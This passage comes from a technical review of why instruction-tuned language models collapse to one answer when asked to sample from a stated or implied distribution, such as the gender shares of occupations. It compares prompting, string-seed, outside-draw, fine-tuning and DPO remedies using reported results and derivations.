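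The base models received three worked examples in the prompt and the chat models received none, which could explain part of the difference. Jang and colleagues removed this problem by keeping the prompt fixed and changing only the weights:

W = W_base + α(W_tuned − W_base)

Setting α = 0 gives the base model, α = 1 gives the tuned model, and α = 1.25 makes the change from tuning a quarter larger. For Qwen2.5-7B, the error rose from 0.198 to 0.459 and then 0.519. For OLMo-2, with SFT as the tuning, it rose from 0.236 to 0.317 and then 0.410. This is the most convincing evidence in the paper because only the tuning differs.

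Other kinds of further training did not cause this damage. Qwen2.5-Coder, which continued pretraining from the same base on trillions of tokens without instructions, scored 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203.

Newer and larger models vary their answers more than GPT-4o does, but most still do badly. The table shows Jang and colleagues' results averaged over the five targets.

| Model | One answer per call (TV) | 20 answers in one call (TV) |
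|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

Only some models give the same answer in every call. With a 70–30 target, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave one answer in all 200 calls, while GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer in 77% of calls. Llama-3.1-8B came within 0.02 of the 70–30 target after post-training, but it missed a fair-coin target by 0.41, which suggests that the close result was luck.

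There is also some evidence of low variety in models from mid-2026. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models predict people's questionnaire answers and their choices in economic games. The standard deviation of the leading general-purpose models' predictions was only 0.53 (Claude Opus 5) to 0.70 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) times that of the human responses. Centaur-70B, a model trained on psychology experiments, reached 0.93. But no prompt stated a target, and the best predictions for individuals vary less than their actual responses, so part of the shortfall is not a fault.

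### Rewording the instruction

The plain request may have been a bad prompt. Jang and colleagues used it and seven alternatives to ask GPT-4o for one answer per call, then used two other prompts to ask for the whole distribution.

| What the prompt contains | Average TV |
|---|---|
| The target only | 0.52 |
| A report of the model's past answers and how far they missed | 0.47 |
| An apology for unclear instructions, with the target restated | 0.48 |
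| The same kind of report, worded as if about another assistant | 0.50 |
| A warning about the bias and a request to counteract it | 0.52 |
| 20 example answers in the target proportions | 0.50 |
| Instructions to work through the choice silently, in steps | 0.43 |
| A sampling algorithm to write out and follow | 0.48 |
| A request for a list of 20 answers | 0.03 |
| A request for the percentages, from which a program draws answers | 0.03 |

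Only two of the prompts that asked for a single answer came close to any target. The prompt with no target missed a 50–50 split by 0.11, and the prompt that warned about the bias missed the 70–30 split by about 0.13. Each missed its other four targets by at least 0.30.

Under the algorithm, the model should write down a random number u between 0 and 1, then answer A if u is below 0.70 and B otherwise. The algorithm is correct, but the numbers GPT-4o wrote for this target all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so every answer was A. On two of the five-option targets, the model often wrote a number and then gave an answer that didn't match it.

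Jang and colleagues call the difference between the last two rows and the rest the KNOWS/DOES split. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) had found the same split earlier, using a biased coin. The prompt gave the probability of heads, but the model's next-token probabilities were far from it. The match was much closer when the model wrote out 30 flips or stated the percentages.

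The same study measured the gap on survey questions, where models had to reproduce the opinions of groups such as Democrats or women. GPT-4's stated percentages missed the real answers by a TV of 0.229, its lists of 30 answers by 0.278 and its next-token probabilities by 0.550. Giving every option an equal share would have missed by 0.363, less than the probabilities did. Some of the difference between percentages and lists is due to the lists being short, since even 30 draws from the true distribution would miss by 0.115 on average.

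Adjusting the temperature helped more here than in the test with A and B. Rescaling the recorded probabilities with a fitted temperature cut GPT-4's error from 0.550 to 0.273 but barely reduced Llama 3 70B's, from 0.495 to 0.469.

### Why an implied target is harder

With an implicit prompt, the model has to recall the real-world statistic before it can reproduce it, and each step can go wrong.

Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to state how Americans had answered each of 100 questions from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Its percentages missed the real ones by a TV of 0.22. Since the model could reproduce a *stated* target to within 0.03, most of that error must come from recall. On two of Meister and colleagues' three datasets, human volunteers guessing a group's opinions missed by more than GPT-4 did (0.250 against 0.204). The share of women in an occupation is probably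 easier to recall than an opinion poll, so the error is probably smaller for the prompts that matter here.

With a collapsed model, however, moderately bad recall makes no difference. Suppose the model recalls that 30% of software developers are women, when the true figure is 21%. A good sampler would have an error of 0.09. A collapsed model answers "male" every time, so its error is 0.21, the same as with perfect recall.

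Errors in recall matter for occupations near an even split. If an occupation is 45% female and the model recalls 55%, it will answer "female" every time, for an error of 0.55. A prompt stating the correct figures would produce "male" every time, for an error of 0.45. So an implicit prompt has all the problems of an explicit one and sometimes also picks the wrong group. This fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that implicit prompts raised the error in every test.

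Jang and colleagues also had GPT-4o answer each survey question 100 times, each time as a different imaginary American, and pooled the answers. The pooled answers missed the real distribution by 0.46, twice as much as the percentages the model stated. Across questions, the size of this error had almost no correlation (0.008) with how well the model could state the distribution, so better knowledge of the statistics would not have fixed the sampling.

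### Asking for many answers at once

If a model can lay out a distribution but can't sample from it, one remedy is to ask for all the answers in a single call. In a separate run on four targets, GPT-4o's errors fell sharply as the list got longer, from between 0.30 and 0.60 for one answer to at most 0.20 for five and at most 0.08 for twenty.

These lists are not random samples. Jang and colleagues compared ten lists of 20 for each target and found that the answers came in almost the same order every time. For a fair coin, the model alternated heads and tails. A list can score 0.03 when a perfect sampler would average 0.04 because the model fits the list as a whole to the target proportions instead of drawing each answer at random.

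That works for somebody who wants 20 short biographies and will use them all, but not for an application that keeps only the first item of each list, because the first item will hardly ever change. Shuffling the list or using every entry would solve this. A short list also can't match every target exactly. Twenty answers can approximate 79–21 as 16 and 4, but for construction jobs, where about 4% of US workers are women, the closest options are no women or one, which is 5%.

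Length is a practical obstacle when one reply must contain 20 full stories. Small models may also have trouble with the format. Meister and colleagues left smaller models out of their benchmark because those models struggled to produce lists of 30, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama in Jang and colleagues' tests produced lists of 20 with an error of at most 0.10 on every target.

### Verbalized sampling

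In verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025, the user prompts the model to write out possible answers with their probabilities. A program can then draw answers at random according to those probabilities. Jang and colleagues tested the method on their 100 survey questions, where its distribution differed from the real one by 0.23. Their own prompt, which is nearly identical, scored 0.22, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

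A user who states a target of 79% and 21% gains nothing from having the model repeat those figures before a program draws from them. The method makes more sense with an implied target, where the model supplies the percentages, but the results can then be no more accurate than the model's recall.

Asking for percentages can also fail on small models because they don't always return usable ones. Qwen2.5-7B returned usable percentages for only 82 of the 100 survey questions, and 18 of those replies were prose instead of the requested format. The percentages it did return were much closer to the survey (0.241) than its pooled single answers were (0.525). An application would need a fallback for questions that get no usable percentages.

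### Changing the wording on every call

A third option is to keep one answer per call but vary the prompt. Jang and colleagues shuffled the order of the answer options, rephrased the question and moved the description of the imaginary respondent within the prompt. GPT-4o's error on the survey questions fell from 0.46 to 0.36. Changing only spaces and punctuation had almost no effect.

Rewording the prompt spreads the answers out without aiming them at a target. On eight survey questions with two options, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's error from 0.150 to 0.222. Jiang and colleagues worded their explicit prompts 100 different ways for each occupation, and three of the four models still gave nearly the same sentiment every time. Rewording is best seen as a low-effort improvement for someone without target figures.

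### String Seed of Thought

Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, got a usable random choice from the model itself by prompting it to write a random string of characters and then calculate its answer from that string, showing the working.

For the software developers, the model could add up the numerical codes of the characters, take the last two digits and answer "male" if the result is below 79. The codes for the very short string "k7Q" are 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243, so the last two digits are 43 and the answer is "male". Misaki and Akiba leave the choice of calculation to the model, which comes up with this one or a more complicated version.

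The table shows the TV for two of their five targets: a 30–70 split, and nine options of which one should get 36% and the others 8% each. Each score is the average of ten runs of 100 calls. A true random-number generator scored 0.040 on the first target and 0.128 on the second.

| Model | 30–70, plain prompt | 30–70, string | Nine options, plain prompt | Nine options, string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
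| GPT-4o | 0.300 | 0.108 | 0.633 | 0.222 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.297 | 0.062 | 0.638 | 0.245 |
| o4-mini-high | 0.280 | 0.131 | 0.230 | 0.148 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.296 | 0.045 | 0.609 | 0.109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.262 | 0.043 | 0.458 | 0.137 |

With the plain prompt, GPT-4o scored exactly 0.300 on the 30–70 target in all ten runs. This is total collapse, which agrees with what Jang and colleagues saw. Two models that write out long reasoning before they answer, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, came close to a true random-number generator when the string was used.

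This seems to conflict with the failure of the written-out algorithm, but Jang and colleagues go too far when they conclude that algorithmic prompts cannot fix the problem. Their algorithm probably failed because it relied on a single number, and the numbers a model picks most often lie in a narrow range. A string has many characters, so adding them up combines many small variations.

The effect is easy to calculate for a 50/50 choice between two answers, decided by whether the sum is odd or even. Suppose each character code is odd 80% of the time. A choice based on one character would have a TV of 0.30. If the characters are independent, the TV for n characters is ½ × (2 × 0.30)ⁿ, which is only 0.003 for ten. Misaki and Akiba prove a general bound of this form. Because the characters in a model's string depend on one another, Misaki and Akiba also prove a bound for that case, which requires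 a more elaborate calculation than a sum.

On the nine-option target, DeepSeek-R1's error fell from 0.446 with 8-character strings to 0.141 with strings of about 24 characters, then rose to 0.264 when the prompt asked for 128. Misaki and Akiba attribute the rise to arithmetic mistakes, since longer strings mean harder sums.

The method also fails if the model uses only part of the string. QwQ-32B did slightly worse at simulating a fair coin with a string than without one. Of 1,000 strings, 947 began with the digit 7. In 50 cases the model based its choice on the first character alone, and nearly all of those choices were tails.

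The string had mixed results with small models. It lowered the error on all five targets for Qwen3-8B, but raised it on both even targets for Qwen3-4B and made Qwen3-1.7B's results for a fair coin about five times worse on the paper's main measure. Small models with more training in reasoning did better.

These targets all involve coins, rock-paper-scissors or plain words, so they don't show whether a model would follow its own arithmetic when the options are "male" and "female", or when the result is a female carpenter. The user also pays for the string and the working in every reply.

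### Drawing the group before writing the prompt

The simplest remedy is to choose the gender outside the model. A few lines of code can draw a random number between 0 and 1, pick "man" if it is below 0.79 and "woman" otherwise, and then request a story about a male or female software developer. If the model follows the prompt, the gender shares will differ from the target only by chance. An application that needs exactly 100 stories can remove this random variation by requesting 79 about men and 21 about women.

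Gadhia and colleagues also had OLMo 3 write 9,600 stories from prompts that stated the person's gender, which gives some idea of how well models comply. The labelling model's label matched the prompt for 90.5% of the stories, was the other gender for 5.5% and was no gender for 4.0%. If mismatches were equally common for men and women, a 21% target would produce about 24% among the stories with a gender label, an error of 0.03. The true error is probably smaller, because some mismatches must be labelling mistakes and a quarter of the stories came from the base model.

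Giving the model access to randomness is less dependable than making the choice for it. Misaki and Akiba gave DeepSeek-R1 either a ready-made random string or a random-number tool, in a test that counts how many of eight replies to an open request are really different. The average was 6.0 with the ready-made string and 5.7 with the tool, compared with 4.7 for an ordinary prompt and 6.2 when the model wrote its own string. The tool did worst of the three sources of randomness largely because the model called it incorrectly, which is less of a problem for current models.

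Naming the group in the prompt can make the people portrayed more alike or more stereotyped, even when an outside draw gets the number of women right. In the final version of OLMo 3, stories about women were about half a standard deviation less varied in content than stories about men when the prompt stated the gender. There was almost no difference when the model chose the gender itself. Meister and colleagues found that models told to answer as Democrats gave "very likely" as their answer 25% of the time when asked whether they would read a given book, compared with 12% for real Democrats.

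It also works only for someone who controls the prompt and knows in advance which attributes the request leaves open. A company generating textbook exercises can do this easily. A general chatbot would have to detect that a user's request involves an electrician of unspecified gender, look up the right share and make a separate draw for every other character in the story.

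## Instruction fine-tuning on examples mixed in the target proportions

Instruction fine-tuning (IFT) trains the target proportions into the model's weights, so it needs no outside random draw. A successfully trained model would answer "female" about 21% of the time to an ordinary request for the gender of a software developer. In theory the method should always work, but in Jiang and colleagues' tests it came close to the target only when the target was an even gender split, and it sometimes increased the error on real-world targets.

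### The procedure

This method starts with a dataset whose answers occur at the target rate. For each occupation, Jiang and colleagues multiplied the number of examples by each group's target share and rounded the result. With 100 examples per occupation, software developers get 79 male answers and 21 female ones, and construction jobs get 96 and 4. They paired each answer with a differently worded request, then trained the model on the full set five times, in batches of four.

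Fixing the counts in advance avoids sampling error. If the trainer drew each answer at random with a 21% chance of "female", the number of women in 100 examples would have a standard deviation of about 4, so the data could easily contain 17 or 25 women instead of 21.

The model has to learn the 79% proportion from how often each answer follows the same kind of request across the whole set, since no single example contains it.

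### Why the loss is lowest at the target

Suppose the answer is a single token. Let pᵢ be the target share of group i and qᵢ the probability the model gives it. Because the examples occur at the target rate, the average cross-entropy loss is

L = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ + Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the target, which training cannot change. The second is the KL divergence from the target to the model, which is zero only when every qᵢ equals pᵢ. Minimising the loss is therefore the same as minimising this KL divergence.

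Let f be the model's probability of "female" for software developers. The loss is L = −0.79 ln(1 − f) − 0.21 ln f, and its derivative is zero at f = 0.21.

| Model's probability of "female" | Average loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.451 | 0.937 |
| 2% | 0.837 | 0.324 |
| 8% | 0.596 | 0.082 |
| 21% | 0.514 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.179 |

The majority answer doesn't take over because an example pushes harder when the model gives its answer a lower probability. Each example pushes the log-odds toward its own answer by an amount proportional to one minus that answer's probability. When the model gives "male" a probability of 92%, each male example pushes by 0.08 and each female example by 0.92. The 79 male examples add up to 6.3 and the 21 female examples to 19.3, so the net push is toward "female". At 79%, both sides total 16.6 and the probability stops changing.

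Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with cross-entropy teaches a model to reproduce whatever spread the data has. Ordinary instruction datasets mostly pair a request with one good answer, so they teach a distribution close to collapse. Jang and colleagues' finding that SFT made models worse at sampling is therefore compatible with using SFT on examples mixed in the target proportions to reduce bias.

### Where practice departs from the theory

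In Jiang and colleagues' example, instruction fine-tuning cut the share of women among software developers in the model's outputs from 8% to 2%. According to the table, this raised the loss from 0.596 to 0.837, at least on the new wordings used for testing.

One possible explanation is memorisation. The derivation treats all 100 wordings as the same request, but each wording appears in training with only one answer. A model that learned which answer belongs to which wording could reduce its training loss to zero, well below the 0.514 of a model that matches the target. It might then treat the 21 female examples as exceptions and answer "male" to any wording it hasn't seen. An even target would give it no majority answer to fall back on, which would fit IFT's much better results there. Jiang and colleagues' scores can neither confirm this hypothesis nor rule it out, because they pool the answers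 to all 100 wordings, but the low learning rate makes extensive memorisation less likely. The model's probabilities for each wording would provide a more direct test. Values near 0 or 1, rather than near 79% and 21%, would suggest memorisation.

The occupations may also interfere with each other. All 14 US occupations share one small set of trained weights, so a general shift toward "male" could reduce the loss on construction jobs while increasing it on software developers. Longer training might then correct the outputs for individual occupations.

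Rare groups make both problems worse. If four of 100 construction workers in the data are women, the model has only four wordings from which to learn that women do this job. If a group's share is below half a percent, rounding removes it from the data, and the model then minimises its loss by never mentioning that group.

Training can also stop too early. Moving from 92% to 79% means reducing the gap between the two logits from 2.4 to 1.3. Jang and colleagues measured a gap of 14.75 for GPT-4o with a stated target, and that gap would have to shrink about 12 times as far to reach 1.3. The net push is at most 21 per 100 examples, compared with 13 for a model that starts at 92%, so a strong prior takes far more training to shift. *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned the same 8-billion-parameter Llama on 750 examples, with the same LoRA rank as Jiang and colleagues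 but a learning rate 200 times as high.

### How much data it takes to restore variety

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested whether SFT inherently tends to cause collapse. They measured variety by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt agree. This is 0.79² + 0.21² ≈ 0.67 for a 79–21 target and 0.85 for a model that answers 92–8, so the ratio of model to target is 1.28. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary too little, and a ratio below 1 means they vary too much.

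They prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model. In this example the gap is 0.18 and the limit is 0.29. As training brings the KL divergence toward zero, the model's variety has to approach the target's.

With little data, random error tends to reduce variety. Suppose two training runs on small datasets produce one model that answers "male" 100% of the time and another that does so 58% of the time. Their average matches the 79% target, but their average collision probability is 0.76, compared with 0.67 for a model that hits the target. Systematic errors can increase or reduce variety, so a small dataset doesn't always cause collapse.

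To test this on real data, Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 2 to 4 billion weights on individual answers to three large opinion surveys: the US General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the international World Values Survey. Each prompt described a person's demographic group and asked for one of several lettered options. The training sets ranged from 8 to 4.7 million answers, and each run made three passes over its set at the higher learning rate.

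Before training, three of the models had median collision ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was already close to the human level, at 0.99 to 1.10. Small training sets made it worse, and its ratio on the General Social Survey rose to 2.22 before coming back down. Beyond about 3,000 examples, the ratios for all 12 combinations of model and survey stayed within 10% of 1.

However, the right amount of variety doesn't guarantee the right shares. A model that made 79% of software developers women would have a perfect collision ratio and an MAE of 0.58. The General Social Survey part covers 376 questions, so 3,000 examples come to about eight answers per question, too few to show the proportions for each one. The models probably learned how spread out survey answers usually are before they learned the shares for particular questions. The total variation distance (TV) supports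 this, because it fell steadily as the training sets grew, from a median between 0.32 and 0.76 before training to one between 0.06 and 0.11 with all the data. Some of the remaining error is noise in the human answers, since some groups had only 60 respondents.

Another experiment trained the same models on human solutions to programming problems and measured how similar the models' programs were. Two models started with too much variety, with similarity ratios of 0.74 and 0.84, and fine-tuning raised these to 0.92 and 1.00. This is good evidence that SFT moves variety toward the level in the data, whether a model starts with too much or too little.

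The survey experiment tested the models only on questions they had trained on, so it doesn't show that they can handle new targets. Skobelev and colleagues did hold some respondents out of training, and the median ratios measured against only those people were still between 1.03 and 1.08.

### Sampled answers or target probabilities

A trainer who knows the target proportions can also include them in every example. Each example then assigns a probability of 0.79 to "male" and 0.21 to "female", instead of 79 examples using "male" and 21 using "female". The loss is the KL divergence between the target probabilities and the model's own.

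The two signals have the same average but different amounts of noise. When the model gives "male" 92%, an example with target probabilities always pushes toward "female" by 0.13. A single sampled answer pushes toward "female" by 0.92 or toward "male" by 0.08. The average is still 0.13 toward "female", but the standard deviation is 0.41. Even if all four examples in one of Jiang and colleagues' batches were about software developers, the noise would be 0.20, larger than the signal. The noise averages out over many batches, so sampled answers should need more training but reach the same result.

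Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained language models on target probabilities to predict how groups of Americans answer opinion polls. They describe two alternatives from earlier work. One repeats each answer in proportion to its frequency, as IFT does. The other keeps only the most popular answer. For the software developers, that would mean 100 examples of "male", and the optimal model would always answer "male".

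The training set covers 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center, each with the answer shares of many demographic groups. The test questions were new to the models and included 133 from the General Social Survey, run by a different institution. On those 133 questions, Llama-3-70B's average Wasserstein distance from the real answers fell from 0.160 with the best prompt to 0.096 after fine-tuning. Giving every option an equal share would have scored 0.208, and a fresh sample of human respondents 0.033. Fine-tuning closed about half of the gap between the best prompt and a human sample.

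Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) compared the two signals directly in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*. They fine-tuned 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion weights on 1,988 requests, each for one random number from a named distribution, such as a bell curve with a given mean and spread. The requests covered 24 families of distributions.

When an answer has several tokens, training on probabilities requires converting the target into next-token probabilities at each point in the answer. If the possible answers were "a man" at 79% and "a woman" at 21%, "a" would have a probability of 1 at the first token, and "man" and "woman" would have 0.79 and 0.21 at the second. Baldelli and colleagues did this for every number the model might write. This version took 189 training steps.

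The version with sampled answers drew 16 new numbers for each request in each of two passes, about 64,000 examples in all, and took 1,988 steps. With these repeated draws, training also no longer rewards memorisation, because the same request appears with different answers.

Both versions worked, and they were statistically indistinguishable after the same number of steps. Baldelli and colleagues used batches of 32 examples, eight times as many as Jiang and colleagues, which reduces the noise. The choice of signal is therefore unlikely to be IFT's main problem. Pairing each wording with several freshly drawn answers would be easy and would also test the memorisation hypothesis.

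### Learning to follow any stated target

Baldelli and colleagues' models learned to follow the distribution stated in each prompt, which is more flexible than learning one fixed target per occupation.

The researchers tested this on 12 families left out of training. These included a yes-or-no draw with probabilities of 10%, 50% or 90%, and a choice among six outcomes with stated percentages. Both have the same form as a prompt that states gender or race shares. The researchers measured error as the Wasserstein distance divided by the width of the target distribution. The table shows the median error over the 12 families for four of the models.

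| Model | Before training | Target probabilities | Sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.313 | 0.237 | 0.209 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.246 | 0.097 | 0.116 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.241 | 0.104 | 0.120 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.635 | 0.149 | 0.112 |

The error typically fell by a factor of two to four across all the models and both kinds of test (new families, and new settings for familiar ones). Rewording the prompt did not undo the gain. Fine-tuning also beat Misaki and Akiba's random-string prompt on all the models compared.

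The results were weaker outside mathematics. When asked for a random day of the week, Qwen3-14B chose Wednesday 80% of the time before training. After training, its most common answer still made up about 40%, compared with 14% for an even split. In another test, models had to write medical multiple-choice questions with the correct answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D, a task similar to meeting an even demographic target in a longer text. Training on probabilities reduced Qwen3-14B's TV from 0.284 to 0.184 but raised Llama-3.2-3B's from 0.066 to 0.187. It also increased the number of incorrectly formatted questions on seven of the 12 models.

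The training also had side effects, most consistently on arithmetic. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short answers without written reasoning may have weakened performance on tasks that need such reasoning.

Baldelli and colleagues did not test demographic targets, so whether a model trained this way would follow a prompt that asks for 21% women is uncertain. Occupational stereotypes may be harder to override than a preference for Wednesday. They see the skill as most useful when the possible answers are hard to list in advance, so that a random-number generator can't be used.

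### Correcting the distribution instead of the model

Another form of supervision needs far fewer resources and leaves the model unchanged. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) collected answer distributions for survey questions from 15 models, either by asking for percentages or by pooling five single answers. They then fitted a regression to correct the model's share for each option and rescaled the corrected shares to add up to 100%.

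The correction improved agreement with the human answers in 94.8% of the combinations of survey, model and prompting method, by 16.3% on average. It usually needed only one to ten examples, each of them one group's complete answers to one question. The test questions were not used to fit the regression, but there were only about nine of them, a tenth of the 92 questions.

Some of the gain probably comes from flattening the distributions. On the World Values Survey, combining the five main models with three ways of collecting answers gave 15 corrected scores for prompts that named no demographic group. Nine of these were exactly 80.3 out of 100, though they had ranged from 46.5 to 75.3 before correction. The most likely reason is that the regression gave every option nearly the same share, whatever the model had predicted. That helps a model whose answers have collapsed, but it adds no information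 about the question.

A single correction for everyone also helps some groups while hurting others. The average score across the main models rose from 69.7 to 81.1 for Central Africa but fell from 86.2 to 84.1 for Northern Europe.

This method could help reduce demographic bias when the target proportions are implied, by correcting the percentages that the model recalls. A program would still have to draw the gender from the corrected distribution and put it in the prompt.

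## Direct preference optimisation and why it collapses to one answer

The loss in instruction fine-tuning (IFT) is lowest when the model's probabilities match the target, whereas the loss in direct preference optimisation (DPO) is usually lowest at a split far more lopsided than the target. This can explain why women disappeared from the software developers in the model's outputs when Jiang and colleagues used DPO with a real-world target, but not their more striking result, an error of exactly 0.500 on every even gender target.

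### The loss

DPO is a shortcut for an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the older method, people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns from these comparisons to score responses, and the language model then trains to get high scores without moving too far from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to pursue the same goal by training on the pairs directly. The loss for one pair is

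L = −ln σ( β [ ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) − ln(π(r)/π_ref(r)) ] )

Here a is the accepted answer and r is the rejected one. π is the probability from the model being trained, and π_ref is the probability from the reference model, a frozen copy. Each inner logarithm measures how far training has raised or lowered an answer's probability. Their difference is the change in the log-odds of the accepted answer against the rejected one.

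The number β scales that change. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, the modelled probability that a rater would prefer the accepted answer. The negative logarithm makes the loss large when that probability is low.

Suppose the accepted answer is "female", the rejected one is "male", and the reference model gives them probabilities of 8% and 92%. Before training, both ratios are 1, so the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.693. If training doubles the probability of "female" to 16%, its log-odds rise by 0.78. With β = 0.1, this raises σ only from 0.50 to 0.52 and lowers the loss to 0.655. A small β means the odds have to change enormously before the loss falls much.

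### The optimum for two answers

Let p be the share of pairs that prefer "male", and u the change in the log-odds of "male" since the start. The average loss is

L(u) = −p ln σ(βu) − (1 − p) ln σ(−βu)

This has the same form as the IFT loss, with σ(βu) in place of the model's probability of "male". It is therefore lowest when σ(βu) = p, which means βu = ln(p/(1 − p)). Solving for the odds gives

new odds = reference odds × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

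IFT makes the model's probability equal to p. DPO instead matches p to a heavily scaled-down measure of the change in the model's odds, so with β = 0.1 it raises the preference odds to the tenth power.

| Pairs preferring "male" | β = 0.1, reference 50% male | β = 0.1, reference 20% male | β = 1, reference 50% male |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| 52% | 69% | 36% | 52% |
| 55% | 88% | 65% | 55% |
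| 60% | 98% | 94% | 60% |
| 79% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 79% |

The last column is a special case in which β = 1 and the reference is even. The DPO loss for two answers then equals the IFT loss, so its optimum is the target. But β is rarely that large. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put typical values between 0.01 and 0.1.

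The proof of amplification covers both DPO and the older method. First, a scoring model fitted to the comparisons gives the two answers a score difference of ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of raters who prefer the first answer. Second, the best language model multiplies each reference probability by e^(score/β). If 80% of raters prefer one answer, β is 0.1 and the reference model gives both answers equal probability, the best model gives the preferred answer a probability of 99.9999%.

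A trainer could in principle cancel the amplification by choosing different preference shares. To move software developers from 92% men to 79% with β = 0.1, "male" would have to win 47.2% of the pairs. This balance would be very fragile, because one more win for "male" in every hundred pairs would move the optimum from 79% to 85% men.

### Preferences and proportions

The amplification is deliberate, because DPO is meant to select good behaviour from everything a model could do, and reproducing every view in proportion to how many people hold it would defeat that purpose. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of people believe. A model should know about it but should not repeat it as true in half of its answers.

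Amplification can also remove noise. In the preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues used for their chat experiments, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement is thought to be random error. If most raters prefer a polite reply and a few pick the rude one by mistake, the model should almost always be polite.

Neither argument applies to the gender of an imaginary software developer. Here, 21 in 100 pairs prefer "female" because women should appear in 21% of the answers, not because those pairs are mistakes or a minority opinion about the best answer. DPO cannot represent this target, because each pair records only that one answer is better than the other. It is better suited to preventing insults, where one response really is better than another.

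### The real-world targets

In Jiang and colleagues' gender data, the rejected answer is always the other gender, so the share of pairs preferring "male" equals the target share of men. A target of 79% men and 21% women should therefore reduce women's share of the outputs almost to zero, as happened for software developers.

Collapse to one answer fits the results less closely across the whole dataset. If a model named only the majority gender in every occupation, its error would be the average minority share, which is the same for all four models. Their actual errors on the US occupations ranged from 0.147 to 0.242. Occupations near an even split could account for some of this range, because the reference model still affects the optimum there. With a target of 55% men, the optimum is 88% men if the reference model starts at 50% men, but 65% if it starts at 20%.

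Training may also have stopped before reaching the optimum. Exact predictions are impossible anyway, because Jiang and colleagues report a β of 0.1 for their own method but none for DPO.

### The even targets

With an even target, each gender is preferred in half of the pairs, so p/(1 − p) is 1. Since 1 to any power is 1, the optimal odds equal the reference model's odds at every value of β.

Jiang and colleagues trained their DPO models with two passes of IFT, then three of DPO. If the reference model was the original model, DPO should have returned the error to roughly the zero-shot level, between 0.25 and 0.36. If it was the model after the IFT passes, DPO should have preserved whatever IFT had achieved. Neither choice of reference model would produce an error of 0.500.

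Experiments on other tasks support the formula. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) added pairs of nearly equal quality to DPO training. For translation, they sampled 32 versions of each sentence and used the two with the closest quality scores as a tied pair. When half of the pairs were ties, the trained model stayed much closer to its reference model, which is the opposite of collapsing, but its translations were worse. The effect was weaker for summaries, where fewer pairs were ties.

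Jiang and colleagues attribute their result to preference optimisation being "mode-seeking", meaning that it pushes a model toward a single best response. The term comes from the penalty that keeps the model near its reference, the reverse KL divergence (from the model to the reference). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this divergence only penalises the model where it puts probability, so the model can concentrate its probability on one peak and put little on the others.

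Reverse KL doesn't account for a collapse here. It matters most when a model is too simple to match the whole reference distribution, but a language model can produce any split between two answers, and the divergence is zero only when its split matches the reference's. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (Omura, Fujita and Kataoka, 2025) shows that even in the textbook case of fitting one bell curve to a mixture of two, minimising reverse KL can spread the curve over both peaks. Also, when the target is an even split, neither answer is the best response.

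### Possible causes of the 0.500 scores

Jiang and colleagues infer from the score that the model settled on a single answer. This is the more likely explanation, but a model would also get an MAE of 0.500 if none of its answers counted as either gender, because both observed shares would be zero and the MAE would be (0.5 + 0.5)/2. The paper doesn't show the answers behind these scores.

If the models did name only one gender for each occupation, they did so in all 15,600 answers, so the other gender's average probability must have been below about 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. The models trained on UK occupations also scored 0.500 on US occupations, so what they learned was not specific to the occupations in the training data.

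One possible cause is that each wording has only one label, as in IFT. If the model treats the wordings as separate questions, the preference for each is 100% or 0%, never 50%. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove that when every response appears in only one pair, the loss keeps falling as the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one grow without limit. A larger β slows this growth but cannot stop it. Jiang and colleagues' pairs reuse the same answers under different wordings, so the proof doesn't cover them exactly, but the situation is similar.

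Single labels could explain why the odds became so extreme, but not why they all favoured the same answer. The labels favoured "male" for half of the wordings and "female" for the other half, so new wordings should have produced a mixture. IFT used equally inconsistent labels and came close to the even target. Chen and colleagues also gave each tied pair only one winner, and their models stayed near the reference.

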